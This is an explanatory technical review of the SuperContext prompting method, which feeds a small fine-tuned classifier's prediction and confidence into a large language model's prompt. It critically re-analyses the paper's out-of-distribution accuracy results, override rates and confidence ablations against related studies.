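# SuperContext: Linyi Yang and colleagues on using small supervised models to make large language models more reliable

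## What the paper proposes and how the method works

SuperContext is a prompting method for large language models. Before the large model answers a question, a much smaller model trained on that one kind of task answers it. The large model's prompt then includes the smaller model's answer and confidence score. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*, which they posted on 26 December 2023, revised in April 2024 and published at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The eleven authors worked at Westlake University in Hangzhou, Peking University and Microsoft.

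Linyi Yang, who led the work at Westlake, is now an assistant professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology, according to SUSTech's *Faculty* page. Several of Yang's earlier papers, listed on the ACL Anthology's author page, *Linyi Yang*, are about reliability. One tests whether financial forecasting models keep their predictions when someone rewords the text. Another introduces GLUE-X, a benchmark that tests language models on unfamiliar data, and the SuperContext experiments take their test sets from it.

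### Some terms

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Pretraining sets these weights so that the network captures general regularities of language from a very large body of text. There are two common ways to apply the pretrained network to a particular task. With fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by training the network further on labelled examples of the task, usually thousands of them. With in-context learning, the weights stay the same and the user puts the task in the prompt, either as an instruction alone (zero-shot) or with some solved examples as well (sixteen in the paper's 16-shot setting).

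The large models in the paper are general-purpose models that generate text. Yang and colleagues use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Llama 2 7B chat, Meta's openly released model with seven billion parameters. The small models have under a billion parameters and are each fine-tuned for one task. Most of the experiments use ELECTRA-large, which has 334 million parameters and had done best of 21 small models on GLUE-X; the question-answering experiments use RoBERTa-large. The paper describes these small models as discriminative, which means they choose among fixed options, such as "positive" or "negative", and give a probability for each instead of composing text.

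Out-of-distribution data are test data from a different source or domain than the training data. In the sentiment task, the small model learns from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and then classifies reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. The task stays the same, but the subject and vocabulary change, so patterns it learned from film reviews may cause errors on reviews of kitchen appliances. Hallucination, the other failure the paper addresses, is an answer stated as fact that has no support in the source text or in known facts.

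### The argument from complementary knowledge

Yang and colleagues assume that the small model has task knowledge from training on the labelled data, and that the large model has domain knowledge from pretraining on a large amount of text. Each should therefore be able to supply knowledge the other lacks, and the gaps in their knowledge should show most clearly on out-of-distribution data.

Many language tasks depend on conventions that no instruction fully conveys. Whether one sentence "entails" another, or whether two questions count as duplicates, depends on where the annotators drew the line, and a model learns this from thousands of their decisions. A prompt is too short to hold them all. The question-answering set in the paper has 130,319 training examples, while the authors had to keep Llama 2's prompts under 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A fine-tuned small model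 gets around this limit by condensing the whole training set into a label and a probability for the case at hand, which take up a line or two of the prompt. The authors call this "supervised knowledge".

By contrast, what the small model learns about the task is tied to its training text. Yang (2024) gave this as the motivation in slides for a research seminar on 29 February 2024, citing a ranking from the GLUE-X work. On unfamiliar data, human performance drops least, ChatGPT-like models drop more, and fine-tuned models drop most. The slides also note that large models still tend to do worse than small ones on these language-understanding tasks. The fine-tuned model therefore starts from a higher level but loses more of it, so a second prediction from a broadly trained model ought to be useful.

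Developers can use SuperContext without changing the large model's weights, which matters when a company keeps them private or when they are too big to train on ordinary hardware. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, had made this point seven months earlier about SuperICL, the closest predecessor of SuperContext. Fine-tuning the small model's 334 million parameters takes little compute, and a new task requires only a new small model. Yang and colleagues say the zero-shot prompt is about a thirtieth as long as a 16-shot prompt. By October 2025 there was enough similar work for a survey, *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025), whose full title lists performance, cost, privacy and trustworthiness as reasons for pairing the two.

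What the argument needs in order to succeed can be written down exactly. Call it an override when the large model's final answer differs from the small model's prediction. Then, for any task scored by accuracy,

$$A_{\text{pair}} = A_{\text{small}} + f - b,$$

where $f$ is the share of test cases in which an override fixes a wrong prediction and $b$ the share in which it breaks a right one. (With three or more labels, an override can also swap one wrong answer for another, which changes nothing.) Domain knowledge in the large model is not enough by itself. It has to produce overrides in the right places, more often than it produces them in the wrong ones. If the large model never overrides, the pair is exactly as accurate as the small model, at greater expense.

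### The algorithm

The paper's Algorithm 1 takes a labelled in-domain dataset, an out-of-domain test set, a small model, a large model and an instruction written for the task.

1. Fine-tune the small model on the in-domain dataset. This happens once per task.
2. For each test case, run the fine-tuned small model and keep its predicted label and its confidence.
3. Join four pieces of text into a prompt: the instruction, the test case, the label and the confidence.
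4. Give the prompt to the large model and take its output as the final answer.

The authors rightly use no labels from the out-of-domain set at any stage, since a user facing unfamiliar data would not have any.

Confidence is the probability the small model assigns to the label it predicts. A classifier of this kind normally computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

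$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}},$$

and the confidence is the largest $p_k$. With two labels it can never fall below 0.5, so a reported 0.55 is close to a coin toss, although a reader who did not know how many labels there were might take it for moderate support.

The paper illustrates the prompt with an easy example from the sentiment task, "Rich veins of funny stuff in this movie." The instruction tells the large model that a 334-million-parameter model fine-tuned on a sentiment dataset has made a prediction, and to use it "as a reference to aid your judgment". The sentence, the prediction (positive) and the confidence (0.967) follow.

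A harder case better illustrates what the authors hope for. The example below follows the paper's layout, but its sentence, prediction and number are invented.

> Sentence: "I wanted to hate this blender, and after a month I have given up trying."
> Model's Prediction: Negative
> Model's Confidence: 0.61

The review is favourable. A small model trained on film reviews might well misread "hate" and "given up", but only by a small margin. With two labels, a confidence of 0.61 means that the raw score for "negative" is only about 0.45 higher than the score for "positive", compared with about 3.4 in the paper's own example. A large model trained on more irony could answer "positive" and correctly override the small model. It could also repeat "negative" because that word is already in the prompt. If the small model had made the same mistake with a confidence of 0.97, which is quite possible on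 data unlike its training set, the high confidence would have pushed the large model towards the wrong answer.

Algorithm 1 sets no threshold below which the large model should disregard the small model's hint, and it gives no formula for combining the two models' probabilities. Any weighing happens inside the large model as it generates an answer. Because the method works only through the prompt, it can run on a model whose internals nobody can inspect, but it is also hard to tell from a single answer whether the large model used the hint or just repeated it.

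### With and without examples

The blender prompt is zero-shot, meaning it contains no solved examples, and this is the main form used with ChatGPT. Llama 2 7B chat follows instructions less well, so Yang and colleagues also gave it a 16-shot prompt. Each example in that prompt contains a text, the small model's prediction and confidence, and the correct label. The test case comes last, with a prediction and confidence but no label. Xu and colleagues print a prompt of this type. In one of their examples, the small model called a pair of news sentences equivalent with a confidence of 0.51, but the correct label was "not equivalent". In the next, the small model was right with a confidence of 0.98. Examples like these could teach a large model to give more weight to predictions with higher confidence, which it would have to work out for itself if given only an instruction.

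Yang and colleagues draw the examples from in-domain data, where the small model is at its best, so the examples are likely to overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar test cases. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large classified 96.44% of SST-2's own development sentences correctly. At that rate, about 56% of random 16-example prompts would contain no mistakes by the small model, and all 16 examples would demonstrate to the large model that copying the small model's answer works.

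The paper's two equations concern the choice of these examples. The first describes ordinary in-context learning. In simpler notation than the paper's, it is

$$P(y \mid x, D) \approx P(y \mid x, S).$$

Here $x$ is the test case, $y$ its answer, $D$ the full set of other solved examples, and $S$ the handful of them in the prompt. The left side is the probability of the answer when the large model sees every other solved example, and the right side is the probability when it sees only the handful. The equation treats the two as about equal, which means the choice of examples hardly matters. The second equation applies the same assumption to SuperContext. Each example now includes what the authors call a receipt, which contains the small model's prediction and confidence, and the prompt can also include a request for an explanation.

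The equations are too generous as a description of how large models behave, and are best read as a statement of what one would like to be true. Yang and colleagues more or less admit this just after the first equation, where they note that the choice of examples, and even their order, can change the results substantially. To compensate, they draw the examples three times and average the results. The equations have no role in the zero-shot form, which has no examples to choose. The notation of the second equation is also loose. It lists the receipt among the things the large model generates, but in Algorithm 1 the small model has already produced the prediction and confidence.

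The optional request, called the interpreter, asks the large model to explain its answer. In the sentiment version, the large model has to rate how much the small model's prediction influenced it, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and name the word or phrase that decided its answer. If the prompt contains solved examples, it also has to identify the ones that mattered. Yang and colleagues tried this only on ChatGPT, again because Llama 2 7B chat did not follow instructions well enough. The ratings are also generated text, and the procedure does not check them against what actually determined the answer.

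### How it differs from neighbouring methods

Like SuperContext, retrieval adds outside material to a large model's prompt, in the form of passages from a search engine or database. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the likeness but say their purpose is "reliable task adaptation rather than knowledge acquisition". For the blender review, retrieval might bring up the manufacturer's specifications, which would not help anyone decide whether the reviewer was pleased. The small model instead supplies its own judgment on that question.

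The comparison with contrastive decoding is less happy. In that method, from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, a large and a small model both assign probabilities to each possible next token, and the procedure favours tokens for which

$$\log p_{\text{large}} - \log p_{\text{small}}$$

is greatest, among those the large model already finds reasonably likely. The small model is there as a bad example. Small models are more prone to repetition and other faults, so subtracting their preferences removes some of the same faults from the large model's text. In one of Li and colleagues' examples the large model leans towards repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", and the subtraction brings out the correct "1961", to which it had given a probability of only 0.1. Yang and colleagues object that the approach needs a contrastive step in training. Li and colleagues state the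 opposite, that it "requires zero additional training", and their two models are indeed frozen throughout. The real differences lie elsewhere. SuperContext treats the small model as the specialist and passes on its verdict, where contrastive decoding subtracts it; and SuperContext needs only the ability to send a prompt, where contrastive decoding needs the large model's token probabilities.

Yang's slide on limitations, headed "Beyond Learning from In-context Examples", contains little more than a link to a paper on proxy-tuning, another related method. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) take a tuned and an untuned version of a small model and add the difference between their scores for each possible next token to the large model's own scores. This requires access to the large model's scores but not its weights. With small models of seven billion parameters,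 they closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its chat version. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) later applied the technique to Llama 3.1 8B, and the result outperformed both the untuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own and the small tuned model. SuperContext passes less information from the small model to the large one, because it only adds a label and a number to the prompt instead of correcting the scores at every token.

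### What the authors claim

Yang and colleagues claim that SuperContext makes ChatGPT and Llama 2 generalize better to out-of-distribution data, and they report that the small and large models together outperform either one alone. They also claim to explain how large models benefit from small discriminative ones, using the interpreter's answers and a comparison of the small model's confidence with the large model's accuracy. Finally, they claim that the method minimizes hallucinations in generative tasks, based on results from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset in which some questions have no answer in the text.

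In his slides, Yang credits SuperContext with a 15% gain "in real-world scenarios". The claim appears beside congratulations from "Epic's CEO" and Weizhu Chen, one of the paper's Microsoft authors. The slides do not include supporting data or name the task or baseline, so the figure cannot count as evidence for the method.

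## Accuracy on unfamiliar data: does the pair beat the small model alone?

Yang and colleagues report that SuperContext, which pairs a small model with a large one, outperforms either model alone on unfamiliar data. It beats the large model by a wide margin. Its lead over the small model is only 0.19 points with ChatGPT and 2.24 points with Llama 2. Almost all of the Llama 2 lead comes from one task, and the figures for that task are inconsistent with each other.

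### The test

GLUE is a standard set of English language-understanding tasks, and more than twenty models had already outscored people on it. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) made it harder by keeping GLUE's training data for eight tasks and assembling 15 test sets from other sources. For example, a model trained to spot paraphrases in the MRPC dataset has to judge pairs of Quora questions and pairs of tweets. All 21 small models did worse on the new sets. ELECTRA-large had the smallest drop, from 89.18 to 74.62. Human annotators, who got instructions and a few in-domain examples, averaged 81.3.

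Yang and colleagues tested SuperContext on up to 3,000 examples from each test set, a total of 43,728 for ChatGPT and 37,438 for Llama 2. They compared it with the small model alone, the large model alone, and the large model with 16 solved examples in its prompt. They picked the solved examples from the training data either at random or with BM25, a keyword-matching formula that ranks them by similarity to the test case. The overall score is the mean over the 15 test sets, so sentiment analysis, with four sets, counts four times as much as grammar, with one.

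"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the small model. Yelp and IMDb reviews had been on the public web for years before OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and only OpenAI knows which of them it used. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that only text from after a large model's training cutoff is certain to be new to it.

They also criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets by popularity, and they argue that the usual test sets are too similar to the training data or too easy. They measure semantic similarity on a 100-point scale, and the film reviews in SST and IMDb, which GLUE-X uses for training and testing, score 84.62. Amazon reviews are much less similar to SST, at 33.70, but they are still easy to classify. ELECTRA-large, trained on film reviews, classified 95.37% of the Amazon reviews and 96.63% of the Yelp reviews correctly. RoBERTa-large,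 a similar model, scores about the same on SST-2's own sentences.

Yuan and colleagues built a harder benchmark, BOSS, by looking for dissimilar test sets on which a fine-tuned model's accuracy falls furthest. One of them is DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool sentiment classifiers. A fine-tuned T5 model, their small-model baseline, scored 47.38 on it, while gpt-3.5-turbo with in-domain examples in its prompt scored 77.18. With such examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 beat T5 on nine of the 15 unfamiliar sets in BOSS, and gpt-3.5-turbo beat it on seven. BOSS favours the large models because its makers picked test sets on which a small model fails. GLUE-X has the opposite bias, since ELECTRA is so strong on several of its sets that a second model has few mistakes to correct.

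### The averages

| Setup | ChatGPT data | Llama 2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone, zero-shot | 66.67 | 55.92 |
| Large model, 16 random examples | 72.28 | 58.54 |
| Large model, 16 similar examples (BM25) | 71.69 | 59.69 |
| ELECTRA-large alone | 79.86 | 76.84 |
| SuperContext, zero-shot | 80.05 | 73.89 |
| SuperContext, 16-shot | not reported | 79.08 |

SuperContext adds 13.38 points to ChatGPT's zero-shot score and 7.77 to its score with 16 random examples. This is a big improvement for someone who would otherwise prompt ChatGPT alone. But using ELECTRA's answers without ChatGPT would have added 13.19 points to the zero-shot score, so ELECTRA's accuracy can explain nearly all of that gain.

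Part of the gain also reflects a weak baseline. About 10.8 of the 13.38 points come from two tasks: MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions are duplicates. ChatGPT alone scored 41.54 across MNLI's two test sets, not far above the 33 expected from guessing, and 43.85 on the set that comes from MNLI itself. Yuan and colleagues got 68.78 from gpt-3.5-turbo on MNLI data, also without examples. The two groups' test samples may differ, but a gap of 25 points suggests that a better prompt would have produced some of the improvement without a small model.

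The comparison with ELECTRA is the harder test. The next table shows it by task, and the last two columns give the pair's score minus ELECTRA's.

| Training set | Task | Test sets | ChatGPT pair, zero-shot | Llama 2 pair, 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 4 | +0.35 | +0.03 |
| MNLI | Entailment, three labels | 2 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| QNLI | Does this text answer the question? | 1 | +0.25 | −0.52 |
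| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 2 | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 2 | +0.27 | +17.04 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | 2 | +0.57 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 1 | −1.99 | 0.00 |
| CoLA | Grammar | 1 | +1.18 | −0.26 |

With ChatGPT, the pair is ahead on six of the eight tasks, which counts in the method's favour. But the average lead is only 0.19 points, or one more correct answer in roughly 500 cases, and it falls to 0.10 if each task counts equally. Because the pair and ELECTRA rarely disagree, the sampling error is probably around 0.09 points, so the lead may well be real for this prompt and this copy of ELECTRA. The paper doesn't show how much the lead would change with another prompt or training run.

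The paper's theory predicts the largest gains where the large model is better than the small one. The clearest such case is the set of Quora question pairs used to test models trained on MRPC, where ChatGPT alone scored 69.94 and ELECTRA alone scored 54.36. The pair scored 55.06, so ChatGPT lost almost all of its advantage once ELECTRA's answer was in the prompt.

### The Llama 2 result

The 2.24-point lead with Llama 2 looks more impressive, and Yang and colleagues call it a "huge performance increase". Nearly all of it comes from MRPC, where the score rises from 37.59 to 54.63. MRPC accounts for two of the 15 test sets, so the rise adds

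$$\frac{2 \times (54.63 - 37.59)}{15} \approx 2.27$$

points to the average, slightly more than the whole lead. On the other 13 sets ELECTRA alone averages 82.88 and the pair 82.84. (These figures use the task scores in the paper's main table. In the appendix, the Llama 2 columns appear to have slipped by a row after MRPC.)

The MRPC figures are suspect. ELECTRA scored 63.60 in the ChatGPT experiment but 37.59 in the Llama 2 experiment. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the different amounts of data, and the Llama 2 run did use 2,604 MRPC examples instead of 6,000. But the score on a random sample of that size should be within two or three points of the full score, not 26 points lower. If 37.59 is an accuracy, as the paper's error table implies, ELECTRA did worse on this yes-or-no task than the 50% expected from random guessing.

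The rise is also too large for the method to have produced. A pair can gain accuracy only through overrides, and the paper reports overrides in 2.05% of the MRPC cases, so it could gain at most 2.05 points there. With that limit, Llama 2's overall lead would be at most 0.24 points, close to ChatGPT's. Either at least one of the published numbers is wrong, or they come from different runs.

Without solved examples, the Llama 2 pair scored 2.95 points lower than ELECTRA. The worst result was on sentence similarity, where ELECTRA scored 80.74 and the pair scored 45.67. Adding a large model can therefore lower scores considerably if it does not follow the prompt well.

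### The case for using the small model alone

SuperContext needs a fine-tuned small model, so anyone who can use it already has a working classifier. Based on the GLUE-X results, there is a good argument for using that classifier alone. ELECTRA-large runs on ordinary hardware. Adding Llama 2 means running a model about twenty times as large for every case. Adding ChatGPT means sending every text to another company and paying for each reply, to get about one more correct answer per 500 texts.

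The small model also gives a probability for each label, so a hospital or a bank could accept its confident predictions and have a person check the rest. SuperContext returns generated text with no probability for the final answer, although the user could still keep the small model's probabilities.

This argument is weakest where the new data are very different from the training data. On DynaSent, a user who trusted the fine-tuned T5 model would have been wrong more than half the time, and might never have noticed without labels for the new data. It could be worth paying for a large model to guard against such cases, but only if it overrides the small model when it should, and on the Quora pairs it mostly failed to. On GLUE-X, then, the small model alone is the better choice for most users, and support for the pair has to come from other experiments.

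### Other pairs of small and large models

SuperContext's predecessor, SuperICL, paired RoBERTa-large with text-davinci-003 and put 32 solved examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested it on GLUE's development data, which resemble the training data, and reported an average score of 89.90, compared with 88.68 for RoBERTa alone. But the eight task scores in the same table average 87.54 and 86.93, so the lead is about 0.6 points, half the reported lead. The pair scores higher on every task, but again MRPC contributes most, with a gain of 2.94 points, or about a dozen of the 408 sentence pairs in its development set.

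Their ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the method one at a time, helps explain why SuperContext gained so little in its zero-shot form. These are the scores on three tasks:

| Version | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large alone | 88.68 | 96.44 | 83.09 |
| Prompt with prediction and confidence, no examples | 88.89 | 96.44 | 83.59 |
| Full SuperICL, with examples | 89.31 | 96.79 | 86.03 |
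| Full SuperICL without the prediction for the test case | 81.23 | 92.43 | 65.69 |
| Average of the two models' probabilities | 73.22 | 95.87 | 76.96 |

The second row is essentially zero-shot SuperContext, and it improves on RoBERTa by half a point at most. The solved examples account for most of the remaining gain, perhaps because they show the large model what the small model's mistakes look like. When Xu and colleagues removed RoBERTa's prediction for the test case, the scores fell most of the way back to those of ordinary prompting. In the last row, averaging the two models' probabilities did worse than RoBERTa alone, so combining the models through the prompt works better than averaging them.

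Xu and colleagues also tested the pair on unfamiliar languages, and the results favoured it more than those on GLUE-X. They fine-tuned a multilingual small model, XLM-V, on English entailment data and tested it in English and 14 other languages. The pair averaged 74.11 and XLM-V alone 73.03. The pair did better in every language except Urdu, where it scored 5.67 points lower. Its gains included 5.05 points in German and 4.31 in Spanish. The large model alone scored 51.18 in Urdu, its worst result, so it was probably replacing XLM-V's correct answers with wrong ones.

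In *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles*, Mojarradi, McCraith and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B the predictions of two to five small models and compared the result with a majority vote among small models alone. The vote scored higher on MNLI (91.39 to 91.27), while the combination scored higher on SST-2 (97.13 to 96.67), MRPC (91.42 to 90.69) and CoLA (70.36 to 65.64). The combination's wins, most of them narrow, deserve some suspicion because its scores are the best of many configurations, chosen after more than 500 experiments. When Llama 3 was paired with a single small model, it did not beat the best small model alone on any of the four tasks.

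The combination did much better at sorting medical exam questions into 21 subjects, such as surgery and pathology. Llama 3 alone scored 79.43 with solved examples in its prompt, the small models' vote scored 68.14, and the combination scored 84.29. Both sides contributed, as the theory of complementary knowledge predicts. However, Mojarradi and colleagues reused small models fine-tuned on MNLI instead of training them on medical labels. The result therefore shows that weak hints can help a stronger large model, but not whether a large model would help a small one trained on the medical task.

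Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, tested the idea with newer large models. The task was to label reviews from SST and DynaSent as positive, neutral or negative. Scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. ELECTRA-large scored 82.76 alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.41 alone, and the two together scored 83.80. Pairing ELECTRA-large with the full GPT-4o gave 83.19, only 0.43 above ELECTRA-large alone. Two runs of ELECTRA-large alone differed by 0.8 points, so chance variation between training runs can change the score by about as much as adding a second model.

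A weaker small model gained more from the pairing. ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, scored 79.14 alone and 82.50 with GPT-4o-mini. The gain also varied with the data. On the second round of DynaSent, which is harder than the first, GPT-4o scored 80.14, ELECTRA-large scored 77.33, and the two together scored 82.06. On the first round, adding GPT-4o to ELECTRA-large lowered the score slightly. ELECTRA had trained on examples from both rounds, so these scores measure accuracy on difficult data more than on unfamiliar data.

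Beno also fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's paid service. GPT-4o-mini rose to 86.70 without ELECTRA's labels, well above every pair of ELECTRA with an untuned GPT model. Adding ELECTRA-large's label to its prompt lowered the score to 83.94, and ELECTRA-base's label lowered it to 81.06. Including the labels during fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. A simpler fine-tuning run, with no instructions in the prompt, cost $16.60 and scored 86.51, while training ELECTRA-large cost $53.26. These costs exclude the fees for using GPT-4o-mini afterwards. Still, they weaken one of the main reasons for SuperContext, that large models are too expensive or too closed to fine-tune.

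### How many labels a small model needs

All of this assumes there is enough labelled data to train a good small model. To find out how much is enough, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on growing portions of eight datasets until they overtook prompted large models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B. This took about 100 labelled examples on average, but the number varied widely. For sorting text into several topics or intents, 30 to 40 were enough to beat zero-shot prompting. SST-2 needed 350, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, needed 4,250.

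The small model needs more labels to beat a large model whose prompt includes solved examples. On SST-2 it needed 9,000, or 20,000 to be ahead after allowing for the variation between runs. Someone with 200 labelled reviews should therefore prompt a large model, while someone with 20,000 can train a small one and expect it to do better on similar text. Pecher and colleagues tested each small model on data from the same source as its training data, so the required numbers could be much higher on unfamiliar text. They also warn that the large models may have seen some of the test datasets in pretraining, which would make prompting look better than it is.

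### What newer models change

ChatGPT's scores here are from 2023, and the newest large models in these experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3, are from 2024. Small models' scores on GLUE have changed much less. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports an average of 89.0 for a recent small model, compared with 88.9 for RoBERTa-large, which has at least 100 million more parameters. Developers still have to choose between large and small models, and *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) treats that choice as a trade-off for systems in production.

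A stronger large model should override the small model's answers more accurately, which would help the pair. It should also do better alone, and once it outperforms the small model, the small model's answer may no longer be worth including. The closest evidence is Beno's fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which scored almost four points higher than ELECTRA-large but lost nearly three when it received ELECTRA's label.

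## Does the large model weigh the small model's answer or copy it?

The large model mostly copies the small model's answer. ChatGPT changed about 3% of ELECTRA's answers, and Llama 2 changed 0.5%. ChatGPT's changes were right more often than wrong, so it does weigh the answers to some extent. Llama 2's changes give much weaker evidence that it does the same.

Copying is often the right thing to do. Take a task with two labels, where the large model on its own would favour one label with probability $p$ and the small model picks the other with confidence $q$. If both numbers are accurate and the two models err independently, the odds in favour of the large model's label are

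$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-q}{q},$$

and the large model should override only when $p$ is greater than $q$. Against the confidence of 0.61 in the blender example, a moderately sure large model should override. Against 0.97 it would have to be almost certain. ELECTRA is more accurate than ChatGPT on most of these tasks, so even a large model that weighed every case perfectly would repeat most of ELECTRA's answers. A low override rate therefore doesn't settle the matter, and one has to look at which answers the large model changed.

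### The overrides

Yang and colleagues report how often each large model gave a different answer from the small model and how often the new answer was correct. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 43,728 | 37,438 |
| Overrides | about 1,320 (3.02%) | about 187 (0.50%) |
| Overrides that corrected a mistake | about 764 (57.88%) | about 98 (52.13%) |

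ChatGPT was right in 57.88% of the cases where it changed ELECTRA's answer, far more often than if it had changed answers at random. On a two-label task, a change is right only when ELECTRA was wrong, so random changes would have been right about 20% of the time. Llama 2 also did far better than that.

A harder comparison is with a simple rule that ignores the text and flips ELECTRA's answer whenever its confidence is close to 0.5. About half of those flips should be right. ChatGPT was right in 764 of its 1,320 flips, which is 104 more than half, or nearly six standard errors, and too many for luck. It was probably using the text as well as ELECTRA's confidence, although the simple rule could also beat 50% on data that mislead ELECTRA so badly that its unsure answers are usually wrong. Llama 2 was right in 98 of 187, about what coin tosses would give. The paper's task-by-task figures for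 Llama 2 add up to about 111 of 193, or 57.5%, which would be mildly encouraging but doesn't match the headline percentage.

ChatGPT also gave up many answers it would have reached alone. Its accuracy without ELECTRA's help differs from ELECTRA's by roughly 13 points, so the two must disagree on at least roughly 13% of cases. With ELECTRA's answer in the prompt, ChatGPT disagreed on 3%. It therefore gave ELECTRA's answer in at least three quarters of the cases where the two would have differed.

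### Do the overrides account for the scores?

The earlier formula gave the change in accuracy as $f - b$. In terms of the override rate $r$, the share $c$ of overrides that correct a mistake and the share $s$ that spoil a right answer, this is

$$f - b = r\,(c - s).$$

For ChatGPT, the formula gives 3.02% × (0.5788 − 0.4212), or 0.48 points over all test cases, compared with the 0.19-point lead in the paper's averages. It predicts scores well on individual tasks that use plain accuracy. On SST-2, it adds 0.34 to ELECTRA's 94.84 to predict 95.18, close to the reported 95.19. It also reproduces ChatGPT's score on QNLI.

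It fails for Llama 2's suspect MRPC score, predicting about 39.2 when the reported score is 54.63, and for ChatGPT on STS-B, predicting about 81.3 when the reported score is 78.75. The choice of metric might explain these failures. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses accuracy alone for SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC, and correlations between predicted and human similarity scores for STS-B. *GLUE-X*, by Yang and colleagues, keeps these metrics.

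F1 can move more than accuracy when a few labels change, but not by enough to explain the reported rise on MRPC. Even if every one of Llama 2's overrides had corrected a missed paraphrase, the average of accuracy and F1 over the pooled cases could have risen by at most about nine points, roughly half the reported rise.

Scoring by correlation could explain the STS-B result, because answers further from the truth lower the score more. A few overrides that were far off could then outweigh a larger number of small corrections. However, GLUE-X rounds the similarity scores in this test set to five classes to make the task resemble the other classification tasks, so it is unclear which metric produced 78.75, and both mismatches remain unexplained.

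### What the confidence score does

When Yang and colleagues removed the confidence score from the prompt but kept the predicted label, ChatGPT's average fell from 80.05 to 78.43. They take this as evidence that the confidence score matters, and it does. Without it, ChatGPT's results are identical to ELECTRA's on seven of the eight tasks. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT copied every answer on those tasks. On the eighth, MNLI, the averages imply that ChatGPT scored roughly ten points below ELECTRA, so it overrode many of ELECTRA's answers there, and most of those changes were wrong.

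The confidence score seems to have led ChatGPT to depart from ELECTRA's answers on the seven tasks and discouraged it from doing so on MNLI. This is the best evidence in the paper that ChatGPT does more than repeat ELECTRA's label. It doesn't show that ChatGPT needed the correct score for each case, because removing the score changes the prompt in other ways too. Any plausible decimal might have had some of the same effect.

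*When Derived Measurements Mislead (2026)* has a control that would distinguish weighing from copying. A large model reads a patient's case along with a heart rhythm derived from an optical pulse sensor, and a smaller model supplies the probability that the sensor's reading is unreliable. In the control condition, the probability comes from another patient and the rest of the prompt stays the same. It would be easy to shuffle ELECTRA's confidence scores between examples in the same way. If ChatGPT's overrides were just as accurate with shuffled scores, it could not have been using the scores to choose them.

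Yang and colleagues also propose what they call a calibration law, which holds that the large model is more accurate on cases where the small model is more confident. Their plots show this for both ChatGPT and Llama 2, and their seminar slides present it as one of the main findings. But a large model that copied every answer would produce the same curve, because ELECTRA, the small model, is itself more often right when it is more confident, as a plot in the paper's appendix confirms. At a given confidence level, ChatGPT's accuracy can differ from ELECTRA's only through the cases where ChatGPT overrides ELECTRA's answer, and there are few of them. A plot of the override rate against ELECTRA's confidence would be a better test. If the large model weighs the small model's answer, it should override often when confidence is near 0.5 and almost never when it is near 1.

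### Experiments that vary the hint

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how language models treat advice by keeping the question fixed and changing the advice. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and several other models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told each model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could set its answer and accuracy. In half the conditions, they hid the tested model's first answer from it. Those conditions are closer to SuperContext, where the large model reads the small model's answer before writing its own.

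Gemma used the adviser's stated accuracy, changing its answer more often when that accuracy was higher. But it changed its answer much too often overall. With its first answer hidden, it switched in 85.0% of the cases where the adviser disagreed. The table compares Gemma with an ideal reasoner, which would switch only when its own confidence was below the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
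|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most striking because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information. Overall, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it by close to the right amount. GPT-4o also gave contrary advice too much weight, but DeepSeek 7B didn't follow the advice at all.

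If ChatGPT behaved the same way in SuperContext, ELECTRA's confidence would affect its answers, but it would still adopt ELECTRA's answer too often. That would fit the confidence ablation and the pair's poor result on the Quora questions. This is only an analogy, though, because latitude questions test recall of facts, while the GLUE-X tasks mostly test judgments about a text in the prompt.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model simply copied the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and displayed an answer as if the model had given it earlier. The model changed wrong answers 74.5% of the time and right answers 8.8% of the time, so it was using the question and not just copying. But it still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

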